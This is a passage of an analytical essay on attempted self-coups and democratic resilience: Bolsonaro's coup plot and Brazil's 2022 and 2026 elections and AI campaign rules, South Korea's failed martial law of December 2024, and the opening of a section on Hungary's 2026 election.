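Bolsonaro nevertheless insisted for years that the system was rigged, which Carothers and Carrier consider the most damaging of his claims. In 2021 he warned that Brazil might have no election the following year. That August the lower house of Congress rejected his proposal to add printed ballots. In July 2022 he summoned foreign ambassadors and told them the machines were unsafe.

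Bolsonaro also drew the armed forces into politics, filling his cabinet and many civilian posts with officers. In 2021 the heads of the army, navy and air force all left over his efforts to control the military, so he had appointed all three commanders he turned to in December 2022.

### Roadblocks and a fast count

On the day of the runoff, the Federal Highway Police stopped hundreds of buses, nearly half of them in the Northeast, where Lula was strongest. The force's director, Silvinei Vasques, had used social media to ask people to vote for Bolsonaro. The night before, Alexandre de Moraes, president of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), had forbidden police operations that interfered with voters' transport. The TSE runs elections and judges disputes about them, and three of its seven members come from the Supreme Court. Moraes summoned Vasques and had the operations stopped. He refused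 to extend voting because he judged that the police had delayed voters but had not prevented them from voting. Abstention was slightly lower than in the first round, so the roadblocks probably kept few people away. In December 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Vasques to more than 24 years for his part in the coup plot.

The TSE declared Lula the winner less than three hours after the polls closed. Arthur Lira, the speaker of the lower house and an ally of Bolsonaro, accepted the result that evening, as did Tarcísio de Freitas, Bolsonaro's former minister, who had just won the governorship of São Paulo. Joe Biden and other foreign leaders congratulated Lula the same night. Many of Bolsonaro's allies had won office that month in elections that used the same voting machines, so a claim of fraud would have cast doubt on their own victories.

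Bolsonaro never conceded. His supporters blocked highways and camped outside army barracks. Three weeks after the vote, his Liberal Party (PL) asked the TSE to discard the runoff votes from about 280,000 older machines. Moraes pointed out that voters had used the same machines in the first round, when the PL won 99 seats in the lower house, and told the party to challenge both rounds or neither. When the party would not challenge the first round, Moraes dismissed the petition and fined the PL and its coalition partners 22.9 million reais (more than $4 million) for litigating in bad faith.

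### The commanders and the draft decree

Most of what is known about the next step comes from the commanders' statements to the federal police, which the Supreme Court unsealed in March 2024, and from their testimony at Bolsonaro's trial in May 2025. On 7 December 2022, at the presidential residence, an aide read out parts of a draft decree to the army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier. Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, Mauro Cid, who made a plea bargain, described an earlier version that provided for a new election and the arrest of two Supreme Court justices and the president of the Senate. Cid said that Bolsonaro had cut the list of arrests to one name, Moraes.

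A week later the defence minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, showed a version to all three commanders. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, asked whether the document meant that the elected president would not take office. When Nogueira did not answer, Baptista refused a copy and left the room.

Freire Gomes and Baptista both told the police that they had rejected the plan and that Admiral Garnier had sided with Bolsonaro. According to Baptista, Garnier put his troops at the president's disposal. In court, Freire Gomes said only that Garnier had declared he was with the president, and would not infer what Garnier had meant. Garnier denied offering any troops. The two commanders also disagree about how firmly Freire Gomes refused. Baptista testified that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead, whereas Freire Gomes remembers only a warning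 about legal consequences.

Both men had an interest in presenting themselves well, but messages from General Walter Braga Netto, Bolsonaro's running mate, support the core of their account. In December 2022 he insulted Freire Gomes and urged an ally to make life hell for Baptista and to praise Garnier. He would have had little reason to pressure commanders who had already agreed.

The two commanders who refused did not report the plan to the police, and in November all three commanders had signed a statement defending the right to protest, which the people camped outside the barracks took as encouragement. Still, Garnier could not have carried out the decree without the army, which is far larger than the navy. Bolsonaro could not make the two commanders obey, even though he had chosen them. A president with AI systems able to do soldiers' work might not have needed their cooperation.

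### The attack of 8 January 2023

Bolsonaro flew to Florida two days before his term ended, and Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace to demand that the military intervene. Police recovered the buildings that evening. Lula put the capital's police under federal command but declined to give the army a law-and-order mandate because he feared the army would take control of the city.

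No unit joined the rioters, but the army kept police out of the protest camp at its headquarters overnight. Police cleared the camp the next morning and detained more than a thousand people. Lula dismissed the army's new commander two weeks later. The Supreme Court has since convicted hundreds of participants.

### The ban and the conviction

In June 2023 the TSE voted five to two to bar Bolsonaro from running for office until 2030 because of his meeting with the ambassadors. One of the dissenters was Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court and who would preside over the TSE in 2026. The ban did little to weaken Bolsonaro's movement, which ThePrint described as still strong before the 2024 city elections.

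A panel of five Supreme Court justices heard the criminal case. On 11 September 2025 it voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of leading an armed criminal organisation, attempting a coup, attempting to abolish democratic rule by violence, and two offences over the damage done on 8 January. It sentenced him to 27 years and three months, Braga Netto to 26 years, Garnier to 24 and Nogueira to 19.

Bolsonaro argued that he had discussed measures the constitution allows and had signed nothing. The dissenting justice, Luiz Fux, found evidence of preparation at most, and held that the court had no jurisdiction over a former president. The majority held that the attempt had begun well before any decree was ready to sign, with the attacks on the voting system, the roadblocks and the pressure on the commanders. The statute, which Bolsonaro himself signed into law in 2021, punishes the attempt itself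 because a successful coup may leave no court free to try it.

The panel dismissed Bolsonaro's appeal in November 2025. The Brussels Times' *Brazilian Supreme Court votes to dismiss ex-president's appeal* reports that Moraes ruled out any reduction of the sentence. Congress then tried to shorten it with a bill that cut the penalties for the coup attempt and the riot. Lula vetoed the bill, Congress overrode the veto in 2026, and the courts suspended the measure, as The Brazilian Report noted in May. By late October 2026, Bolsonaro was serving his sentence under house arrest in Brasília.

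### The runoff of October 2026

Jair Bolsonaro's eldest son, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, ran for president in his place. Flávio led the first round on 4 October with about 47 percent to Lula's 45, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 percent to 48.21. His margin of 4.43 million votes was about twice his 2022 margin, and turnout was the highest since 2006.

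The 2026 election was in one important respect an easier test than 2022, because the losing candidate did not control the police, the defence ministry or any other part of the federal government. It could show whether the losing side would accept the result, but not whether a sitting president would accept defeat.

The dispute began at about five o'clock, as the polls were closing, when the Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin ordered voting extended by two hours nationwide, against the advice of electoral prosecutors. Lula's campaign had asked for longer voting hours because of transport problems, and Flávio's had asked for them in five southern and south-eastern states after heavy rain. Zanin had been Lula's defence lawyer before Lula appointed him to the court.

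Flávio refused to recognise the result and announced that he would ask for the election to be annulled. According to Europa Press' *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales* (2026), he argued that Zanin had changed the rules midway, overridden the specialised electoral court and treated voters in different places unequally. He also complained that his party's observers had to leave the room where the TSE processes the results.

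Some of this was fair. Nunes Marques, by then president of the TSE, said that the extension was unprecedented and had caused difficulties. Thousands of machines had already closed, and their software does not allow officials to reopen them. The court had to block incoming tallies so that its staff could not see them while people were still voting. But he said that none of this had altered the count, and he expressed "absolute" confidence in it.

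The figures support him. The court recorded 34,393 votes after five o'clock, according to Sputnik Brasil's *TSE confirma que menos de 35 mil votos foram registrados durante prorrogação* (2026), and many of those voters could have voted anyway because they were already in the queue. Discarding all of these votes would have changed Lula's margin by less than one percent. The complaint about unequal treatment also concerns people who might have voted at the 473,065 polling stations that had closed by ten past five. The 24,268 stations that stayed open took only 8,673 votes during the extension. At the same rate, the closed stations would have added about 170,000 votes, far too few to change the outcome even if all of them had gone to Flávio.

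No court ruled on the annulment, because Flávio dropped the idea the next day. Imirante's *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição* (2026) reported that TSE judges had already indicated that they did not expect a request to succeed. Sputnik International's *Bolsonaro, Who Lost Brazilian Presidential Runoff, Drops Demand to Annul Results* (2026), citing Folha de S.Paulo, reported that supporters and lawyers persuaded him that the case was weak and the institutional risks serious.

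His allies had also left him little room to contest the result. The centrist and conservative parties that hold the balance of power in Congress congratulated Lula, Grandi (2026) reported in *Aliados de Flávio Bolsonaro reconhecem vitória de Lula e descartam anular eleição*. The PL accepted the result in a note signed by its president, Valdemar Costa Neto, who had led the party when it tried to have the runoff votes discarded in 2022. The fine and prison sentences that followed that election may have made him more cautious, but the wider margin in 2026 may have done so too.

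Foreign recognition was less uniform than in 2022, when Washington helped to isolate the loser. Naharnet's *Bolsonaro's party says it recognizes Lula's election win in Brazil* (2026) reports that several right-wing governments in Latin America accepted Lula's victory, while Donald Trump said that it "looked like another rigged election". The result stood even though the US president had echoed the loser.

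The legal contest moved to the conduct of the campaign. Flávio accuses Lula of abusing political and economic power by announcing a series of social spending measures before the vote. O Dia's *TSE ainda irá julgar 29 ações eleitorais de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports that 15 suits against Lula and 14 against Flávio were pending at the TSE at the end of October. A right-wing party, Novo, wants the court to remove Lula and the vice-president, Geraldo Alckmin, from office, though specialists consider this unlikely, according to Prazeres (2026), in *O que diz a ação no TSE que pede cassação da chapa*. Senator-elect Deltan Dallagnol, whom the same court stripped of a seat in the lower house in 2023, defends the suit. The TSE has approved the accounts of Lula's campaign and set the formal certification of his victory for 10 December, as Terra's *TSE marca para quinta-feira diplomação de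 Lula e Alckmin* (2026) reports. The new term begins on 5 January.

### Rules on AI in campaigns

The TSE has also written some of the world's strictest rules on AI in elections. Since 2024, campaigns have had to label AI-made material, and they may not use chatbots that simulate a conversation with the candidate. They also may not use deepfakes (synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's voice or image) to help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted agreed. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose the right to run or, after winning, be removed from office. Platforms can be liable if they fail to take such material down promptly.

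In March 2026 the court added a ban on new AI-made material showing candidates, effective from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also prohibited AI companies from letting their systems recommend candidates, even when a user asks.

In the campaign's best-known deepfake case, the PL opened its convention with an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro, who told delegates that he had been "silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked them to welcome Flávio as their candidate, according to The Brazilian Report. The real Bolsonaro would certainly have approved of the deepfake, but he was under house arrest and legally barred from making such a speech himself. The PT's federation complained to the TSE the next day. The court used the case to set new standards for what it treats as a deepfake in political advertising (AP, 2026).

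The avatar let Bolsonaro get around a court order, which is a stronger objection than the usual one to deepfakes, that they deceive people about what someone said. Everyone at the convention knew where Bolsonaro was, and he plainly wanted to send the message. The objection about the court order would apply equally to an actor reading his words.

There is little evidence on how much difference the rules made in 2026. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula e Flávio acionaram TSE quase mil vezes* (2026) reports that the two campaigns went to the TSE almost a thousand times from mid-August. That figure covers complaints of every kind, so it measures how readily campaigns litigate, not how much AI material voters saw. Lula claimed in his victory speech to have defeated foreign interference through digital platforms, whereas Nunes Marques said observers had certified that there was no outside interference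 in the electoral process. Both could be right if Lula meant propaganda and the observers meant the voting system. The grounds Flávio gave for annulment did not involve AI.

The heaviest penalty, removing the winner, is also hard to use. A case takes months, and by then the court would have to overturn the choice of 64 million voters because of a campaign's videos. The rules therefore depend mostly on judges' power to order videos offline, which they can do within hours.

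### Did the judges take too much power?

Critics were making this complaint well before the 2022 election. In 2019 the Supreme Court's president opened an inquiry into threats and false news about the court without a request from prosecutors, and chose Moraes to lead it without the usual random draw. The court was therefore victim, investigator and judge at once. Moraes used this and related inquiries to order searches and suspend social media accounts. During the 2022 campaign the TSE gave itself the power to order false claims about elections removed within two hours. In 2024 Moraes blocked the platform X throughout Brazil for more than a month.

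The trial raised similar objections. Moraes oversaw the case and voted on the verdict, although the plotters had allegedly planned to kill him. The panel also included Zanin and Lula's former justice minister, Flávio Dino. Because the Supreme Court heard the case directly, Bolsonaro had no higher court to appeal to. Fux argued that at least all 11 justices should have judged the case.

Defenders of the court reply that the institutions that should have acted did not. Bolsonaro's prosecutor-general was reluctant to pursue him, and the speaker of the lower house left well over a hundred impeachment requests unanswered. The full Supreme Court upheld the 2019 inquiry by ten votes to one. Defenders also point out that disqualifying every judge a defendant has threatened would let defendants choose their judges. Bolsonaro's trial was public, he had lawyers of his choice, and some of the most damaging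 testimony came from commanders he had appointed.

This reply is persuasive about the conviction but much less so about orders from single justices. In a trial, the defence can contest the evidence and several judges vote on the conviction, whereas one justice's order can take effect before anyone else has examined it. Zanin's extension of voting hours is the clearest example. Moraes faced a similar decision in 2022, with far better evidence that police had obstructed voters, and let the polls close on time. Zanin's order added few votes and gave the loser his main argument against the result.

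Such powers also pass between political sides. Justice Nunes Marques became the first of Jair Bolsonaro's appointees to lead the TSE (The Rio Times, *Nunes Marques Leads Brazil Electoral Court Before 2026 Vote*). He partially suspended a poll that showed Flávio losing six points after a scandal (The Brazilian Report, *Flávio Bolsonaro wanted a poll to vanish*). He also ordered a Lula campaign video taken offline, an order the TSE was still reviewing in December (Diario de Pernambuco, *TSE volta a analisar ação de Flávio contra Lula*, 2026). The right complains of too little intervention as well as too much. In *Oito abusos eleitorais de Lula que não foram contidos pela Justiça*, Silva and Ramalho (2026) list eight alleged abuses by Lula's campaign that they say the court failed to stop.

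The day after he lost the runoff, Flávio said that a Supreme Court justice had ordered him to surrender his passports. He said the order was based on a remark by his brother Eduardo, who had told an American podcast that he would want Flávio to leave the country if he lost. Police are investigating Flávio for corruption over the financing of a film about his father, so a judge could have had good reason to fear that he would flee. But the order came while he was still contesting the result, and it let him present himself as the court's next victim.

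## South Korea's defeat of martial law in December 2024

Bolsonaro's decree stayed a draft because two commanders refused to back it, but President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea announced his on live television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. People who already had their orders then had to decide whether to obey, many of them colonels, military lawyers and ordinary soldiers. Parliament voted the decree down in under three hours, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

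Yoon, a conservative and a former prosecutor general, won the presidency in 2022. His People Power Party (PPP) never controlled the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament, and the opposition Democratic Party kept its majority in the April 2024 election. By December the opposition was cutting his budget and demanding an investigation of his wife, and it had filed 22 impeachment motions against officials during his term.

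The constitution lets a president declare martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of all 300 members of the Assembly demands that he do so. Yoon's decree could therefore last only if he kept the number of legislators voting to lift it below 151.

### The night of 3 December

Shortly before the broadcast, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. Several, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, later testified that he told them his decision without inviting discussion (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Yoon went ahead without the signatures of Han and the relevant ministers.

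The military's decree took effect at 23:00. It banned all activity by the Assembly, local councils and political parties, along with demonstrations and strikes. It put the news media under military control, ordered trainee doctors who had walked out to return to work within 48 hours, and allowed arrests without a warrant.

Police began restricting access to the Assembly before eleven. Yoon phoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade, according to the judgment in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Some legislators were already inside. Others climbed the perimeter fence, and some never got in. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his journey and climb over the fence, and asked viewers to come to the Assembly. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, 67, also climbed the fence.

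Thousands of people gathered outside the National Assembly, and television channels kept broadcasting despite the decree. ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* describes how Ahn Gwi-ryeong, a Democratic Party spokesperson, grabbed a soldier's rifle and shouted "Aren't you ashamed?" The soldier raised the weapon towards her, then backed away.

The first helicopters landed at about 23:40 with troops from the Army Special Warfare Command, led by Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun. Some of the troops broke windows and entered the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors. The Capital Defense Command, under Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, sent about 200 soldiers by road. About 40 of them reached the grounds, but none entered the building.

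The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon ordered the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside" while there were still too few legislators in the chamber for a vote. Woo put a motion to end martial law before the chamber at 1:00, and it passed two minutes later by 190 votes to none, with 18 of the votes coming from Yoon's party, the PPP. Most PPP members stayed away, and their floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, has since gone on trial, charged with obstructing the vote. One of Choo's colleagues testified that when he saw a military helicopter that night, he thought "Yoon had lost his mind", according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-tae, who testified as a witness* (2026).

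Yoon did not give in at once. Soon after the vote, he went to the martial law control room in the Joint Chiefs of Staff building. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the acting defence minister told parliament Yoon had gone there to encourage staff. But an officer who overheard Yoon's calls to Lee Jin-woo testified that Yoon wanted the troops to keep trying to enter even if the motion passed, and that Yoon said he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. The soldiers withdrew without having fired on the crowd, and the cabinet approved the end of martial law at about 4:30.

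### Delays and refusals

Most of the table below comes from *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), in which Yoomin Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, lists officials who resisted. The entry for Lee Jin-woo is his own account, as The Korea Times (2024) reported it.

| Person | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Col. Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to Seoul's airspace | Let the special forces' helicopters in | Refused three times because nobody would clearly state their purpose |
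| Col. Cho Sung-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Bring legislators out of the Assembly | Told follow-up troops to wait and not cross the Seogang Bridge |
| Lt. Gen. Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense Command | The same, by phone from Yoon | Said yes, heard from subordinates that it was impossible, and did not repeat the order; withdrew his troops after the vote |
| Lt. Col. Kim Hyung-ki, special forces | Drag out legislators and disperse the crowd | Stalled |
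| Col. Yoon Bi-na and six other lawyers, Defense Counterintelligence Command | Seize the election commission's servers | Objected that this would be unlawful |
| Lt. Col. Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps | Set up a joint situation room with police | Advised that the order was illegal; the corps sent no troops |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the National Intelligence Service | Help military counterintelligence arrest people on a list | Did not do so, and later told parliament about the order |
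| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Arrest legislators and locate people on a similar list | Did not do so, but had police close off the Assembly |

Several of these entries are disputed. Won credits Kim Moon-sang with delaying the helicopters by 40 minutes, but *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) includes a radio transcript that shows a 12-minute wait. Controllers told the helicopters to hold at 22:59 and let them in at 23:11. Even if the delay is counted from Kim Moon-sang's first refusal at 22:46, it lasted 25 minutes.

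For months, those involved disputed whether there had been an order to remove legislators. Yoon denied it before the Constitutional Court, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). Kim Yong-hyun, then defence minister, claimed that he had told commanders to bring out the *yowon* (agents) and that they had misheard the word as *euiwon* (legislators). Kwak rejected this and said that Yoon had told him over a secure line to "drag out the people inside", The Korea Times (2025) reported.

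In February 2025, Lee Jin-woo declined to say whether he had received such an order and called the declaration legitimate, according to China Daily (2025). But Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee* reports that in May he told a military court Yoon had ordered him to "break down the door and drag them out". The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon gave the order, and witnesses from two separate commands describe it in nearly the same words, so there is little reason to doubt it.

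It is less clear who disobeyed. Three days after the decree, Kwak told opposition legislators that he had thought the order was illegal and had not passed it on. But one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak phoned him between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m., relayed the president's order and told him to cut the electricity if necessary, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*.

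Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is the most contested. The defence ministry decorated him in September 2025 for refusing an illegal order. Cho Eun-suk, a special counsel (an independent prosecutor whom parliament authorises for a particular case), had found that the colonel acted passively or refused orders, and did not charge him. But a second special counsel, Kwon Chang-young, indicted the colonel in August 2026 for taking part in the insurrection.

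Kwon's team alleges that Colonel Cho sent counter-terrorism troops to the Assembly and passed on the order to remove people from it. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* quotes his alleged instruction to leave firearms in the vehicles, "take your batons and move in", and says he did not tell the units to stand by at the bridge until around 1 a.m. The prosecutors also say he was still directing troops into the Assembly grounds after the vote (최, 2026, *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*). In his defence, Cho says he thought the deployment was an unannounced drill and deliberately kept the troops at the bridge to avoid a clash, as Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports.

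He may have first relayed the order and then blocked it. If the 1 a.m. time is right, though, his halt at the bridge came too late to explain how legislators could vote at 1:02. It would have mattered more afterwards, when Yoon still wanted troops inside.

Kwon also indicted Hong Jang-won, alleging that Hong had his staff set up contacts with military counterintelligence and sent people to the police situation room. Hong had testified that Yoon told him by phone to round everyone up. Cho Tae-yong, Hong's director at the time, disputed Hong's account of the note where Hong had written the names, according to Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon's trial*. Cho is a weak witness on this point because he faces insurrection charges. The Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that Yeo In-hyung, whose Defense Counterintelligence Command was to make the arrests,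 has denied that it ran an arrest team and has reversed earlier statements. The Constitutional Court nevertheless found that the defence minister had told Yeo to locate the speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest.

Police chief Cho Ji-ho only partly belongs on the list. He may have ignored the arrest order, but he carried out the blockade order, which most threatened the vote. Newsday (2025) reported that the Constitutional Court removed him from office in December 2025 because he had "actively disrupted" the legislature's work.

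South Koreans disagree about whether to prosecute people who obeyed first and stalled later. Hankyoreh21's *조성현 대령의 그날, '공'과 '과' 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) describes opinion as split over whether the case against Colonel Cho is a principled investigation or overreach. Convictions would encourage officers to refuse at the start. They could also give an officer who has already sent troops less reason to change sides. Several of the people who slowed the operation that night had first cooperated with it.

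### Refusal, poor planning and speed

Cho Eun-suk's investigation concluded that Yoon had been planning martial law for more than a year, since before October 2023, when he appointed Kwak, Lee Jin-woo and Yeo to their commands. The evidence includes a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a former intelligence commander, with a list of personnel that matched the later appointments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection Concludes 180-Day Probe* (2025). Newsday (2025) reported that Yoon and his associates also removed a defence minister who opposed the plan. Critics accused the investigation of overreach because judges rejected six of its 13 requests for detention warrants, but that objection is more about how it treated suspects than about the evidence for planning.

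The operation was still badly organised. General Park An-su, whom Yoon had named martial law commander, told parliament that he had not known about the deployment and that nobody had set up a working command post, as Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Claims "Mandated by the President* reports. Park had an obvious reason to plead ignorance. The pilots' radio traffic is better evidence because they were not defending themselves. Crews asked why the soldiers had not boarded, and one reported leaving the flight log behind.

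A legislator who looked into the deployment said that the aviation unit had neglected its preparations because it expected a cancellation, and that the first troops arrived 48 minutes after the ordered time of 23:00, Asia Business Daily reported. The airspace controllers' refusal accounts for 12 to 25 minutes of the delay, so poor preparation probably delayed the troops at least as long. Secrecy may explain much of the poor preparation, since Yoon could confide in a few generals he had chosen but could not rehearse with pilots and battalion commanders without a serious risk of a leak.

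Because the legislators voted quickly, the delays kept some reinforcements from arriving before the vote. One group of helicopters flew back to the special forces' base for more soldiers and took off again at 00:54, but did not land at the Assembly until 01:14, 12 minutes after the vote. Reporters surrounded them, and they left about three minutes later. More brigades were preparing to move, including some from the south-west that were due in Seoul on 4 December, so the Assembly would have faced a much larger force if it had acted more slowly.

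The best explanation for what the troops did once they arrived is that they refused to use force. Armed special forces were at the building for more than an hour before the vote, and unarmed staff blocking the way with furniture could not have held them off for long if the soldiers had been willing to use force. But their restraint was tested only briefly, because the order to drag legislators out reached Kwak's brigade commander at most 12 minutes before the vote. Nobody knows how many soldiers would have kept stalling if the confrontation had lasted until morning.

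After the Assembly voted at 1:02 to lift martial law, the officers also had a legal reason to stop, but that would not have been enough by itself. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's demand to lift martial law. *Testing Democratic Resilience* (Won, 2025) contrasts that precedent with 2024, when citizens, soldiers and officials treated the vote as binding. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to "citizens' resistance" and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. A government might one day automate some of those duties, such as clearing aircraft or guarding a door.

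### Impeachment and removal

Impeaching a president takes 200 votes, and the opposition had 192. The first attempt failed on 7 December 2024, when nearly all PPP members boycotted it and only 195 legislators took part. Hong had told parliament about the arrest list the day before, and the list included the PPP's leader, Han Dong-hoon. Han endorsed impeachment on 12 December, the same day Yoon vowed on television to "fight to the end". Two days later the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85, with at least 12 votes from his own party.

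The case then went to the Constitutional Court, where three of the nine seats were vacant. Han Duck-soo, now acting president, would not fill them, so the Assembly impeached him too, and his replacement appointed two judges. Meanwhile, the presidential guards kept investigators from arresting Yoon until 15 January 2025. When a judge extended his detention, hundreds of his supporters broke into the courthouse, smashed doors and equipment, and searched for the judge.

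On 4 April the eight judges unanimously removed Yoon from office. He had argued that he declared martial law only to warn the public about the opposition. The judges ruled that the law does not allow martial law for that purpose, and that Yoon went beyond a warning when he sent troops to obstruct the Assembly. They also criticised the opposition for failing to seek compromise, but held that Yoon could have used vetoes, the courts and public persuasion. Lee Jae Myung won the early presidential election on 3 June with 49 percent of the vote to 41 for the PPP's candidate.

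### The trials

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years, police chief Cho Ji-ho 12 years and the Seoul police chief 10, according to Korean Law Demystified's *Former President Yoon Suk-yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026).

The judges treated sending the army to stop the Assembly from functioning as the decisive act, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because that could deter a president from acting in a real emergency. Since the crime depends on the use of force, a president who weakened parliament without soldiers would not have committed it.

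Yoon and the prosecutors both appealed, and in October the prosecutors again asked for the death penalty because they considered a life sentence too lenient, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). The verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to Hwang's *Two years after martial law* (2026). Yoon's separate seven-year sentence for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and using the presidential guards to resist arrest became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld it.

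In another case, prosecutors accuse Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons North Korea had sent south. A court sentenced him to 30 years in prison in June 2026, but the Seoul High Court cut this to 23 on 4 December. It ruled that the crime of benefiting the enemy requires actual damage to the country's military interests, a narrower reading than the lower court's. The judges still found that he had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, and called the plan "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

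The PPP, the main opposition party, still defends Yoon after a court convicted him of trying to shut down parliament and sentenced him to life in prison. After the sentence, its new leader, Jang Dong-hyuk, refused to break with Yoon and accused the government of controlling the courts. The appeal court's narrower reading in the drone case and the rejected detention warrants are evidence against that accusation.

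### A sudden threat and a gradual one

Yoon's declaration of martial law was a failed self-coup rather than backsliding followed by recovery. The episode was far too short to meet Somer and McCoy's criteria for backsliding. Democracy had eroded somewhat beforehand, as when his government's prosecutors raided news outlets over reports unfavourable to him. But in December 2024 the opposition controlled parliament, the Constitutional Court was independent and the press was free. Removing Yoon therefore largely restored democracy to its state before the declaration, whereas Poland's disputed judges stayed on after the government that installed them lost office.

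Martial law was also unusually easy to recognise. Everyone learned of it at the same moment, older South Koreans remembered military rule, and the constitution gave legislators a remedy they could use the same night. Slow erosion is seldom as easy to recognise or reverse. A change to judges' retirement age or to a broadcaster's board gives most citizens no reason to go out and protest in the middle of the night, and lawyers can argue about its legality for years.

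Yoon turned to soldiers partly because he lacked the votes in parliament. Governments that erode democracy gradually usually have those votes, as Law and Justice did in Poland, and can change the rules by passing laws. The Assembly's success is therefore weak evidence of what a legislature can do when the incumbent's party controls it. It does show the value of an opposition that still holds seats when an emergency comes, and of ruling-party members willing to break with their leader.

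The case offers better evidence about how much a leader depends on loyal subordinates. Yoon spent more than a year placing trusted generals in key commands, but this was not enough because the operation also needed pilots, lawyers and battalion commanders he had not chosen. An incumbent with ten years in office could replace far more of those people.

Compliance that night also varied with how ordinary the order seemed. Police closed the gates, which resembles routine crowd control, but soldiers held back from dragging out legislators. Prosecutors allege that several civilian officials cooperated through paperwork. Shim Woo-jung, then prosecutor general, allegedly had staff list prosecutors to send to the martial law command. Shin Won-sik, the national security adviser, is accused of helping to send allied governments messages that justified the decree, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special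 counsel concludes 180-day probe into ex-President Yoon, key officials* (2026). He had opposed martial law earlier that year as defence minister. If these charges hold up, even an opponent of the plan cooperated when the task involved only messages, and gradual backsliding consists mostly of tasks like that.

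## Hungary's 2026 election and the government that campaigned with AI

Hungary's government eroded democracy almost entirely through legal changes. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution without opposition votes. They governed for sixteen years, most of them with that majority. On 12 April 2026 they lost to Tisza, a party that had been a serious force for only two years.

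Fidesz and its allies filled the campaign with AI-made videos. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other EU country had seen governmental actors spread deepfakes on such a scale. The researchers' employer, the Budapest research institute Political Capital, had long criticized Orbán's system, but it also collected most of the available data on the campaign. The election is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of AI propaganda by an incumbent, although a poorly controlled one.

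### Sixteen years of advantages

Fidesz passed a new constitution and a new electoral law in 2011. The electoral law roughly halved the size of parliament, abolished the second round of voting in constituencies, and fixed constituency boundaries in a statute that only a two-thirds majority can change. In 2024 Fidesz redrew more than a third of those boundaries. Some change was due because people had moved, but no independent body took part. Budapest, an opposition stronghold, lost two of its 18 seats.

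The party protected its appointees in a similar way. OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, describes the long terms given to the heads of judicial and oversight bodies as a pillar of the system. Another pillar was the cardinal law, a statute that takes two thirds of parliament to pass or amend. The constitution requires such laws in about 35 areas. A new government with an ordinary majority would therefore have been unable to replace these officials or change the cardinal laws they enforced.

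Pro-government outlets made up more than 80 percent of traditional media, according to the *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), which Political Capital compiled with five other civic groups. State advertising went disproportionately to media owners friendly to the government. On M1, the state television channel, the government and Fidesz together received about 65 percent of news airtime, mostly neutral or positive in tone. Tisza received 29 percent, most of it negative. The M1 figures come from Hispán (2026), *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

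Fidesz also campaigned with public money. Since 2018 the campaign rules had exempted government communication, so the state could pay for billboards and mailings that repeated the party's slogans. Parliament abolished the limits on campaign spending in 2025. The government had also been able to rule by decree since 2022 under a "state of danger", which it justified by citing the war in Ukraine and used for many unrelated purposes.

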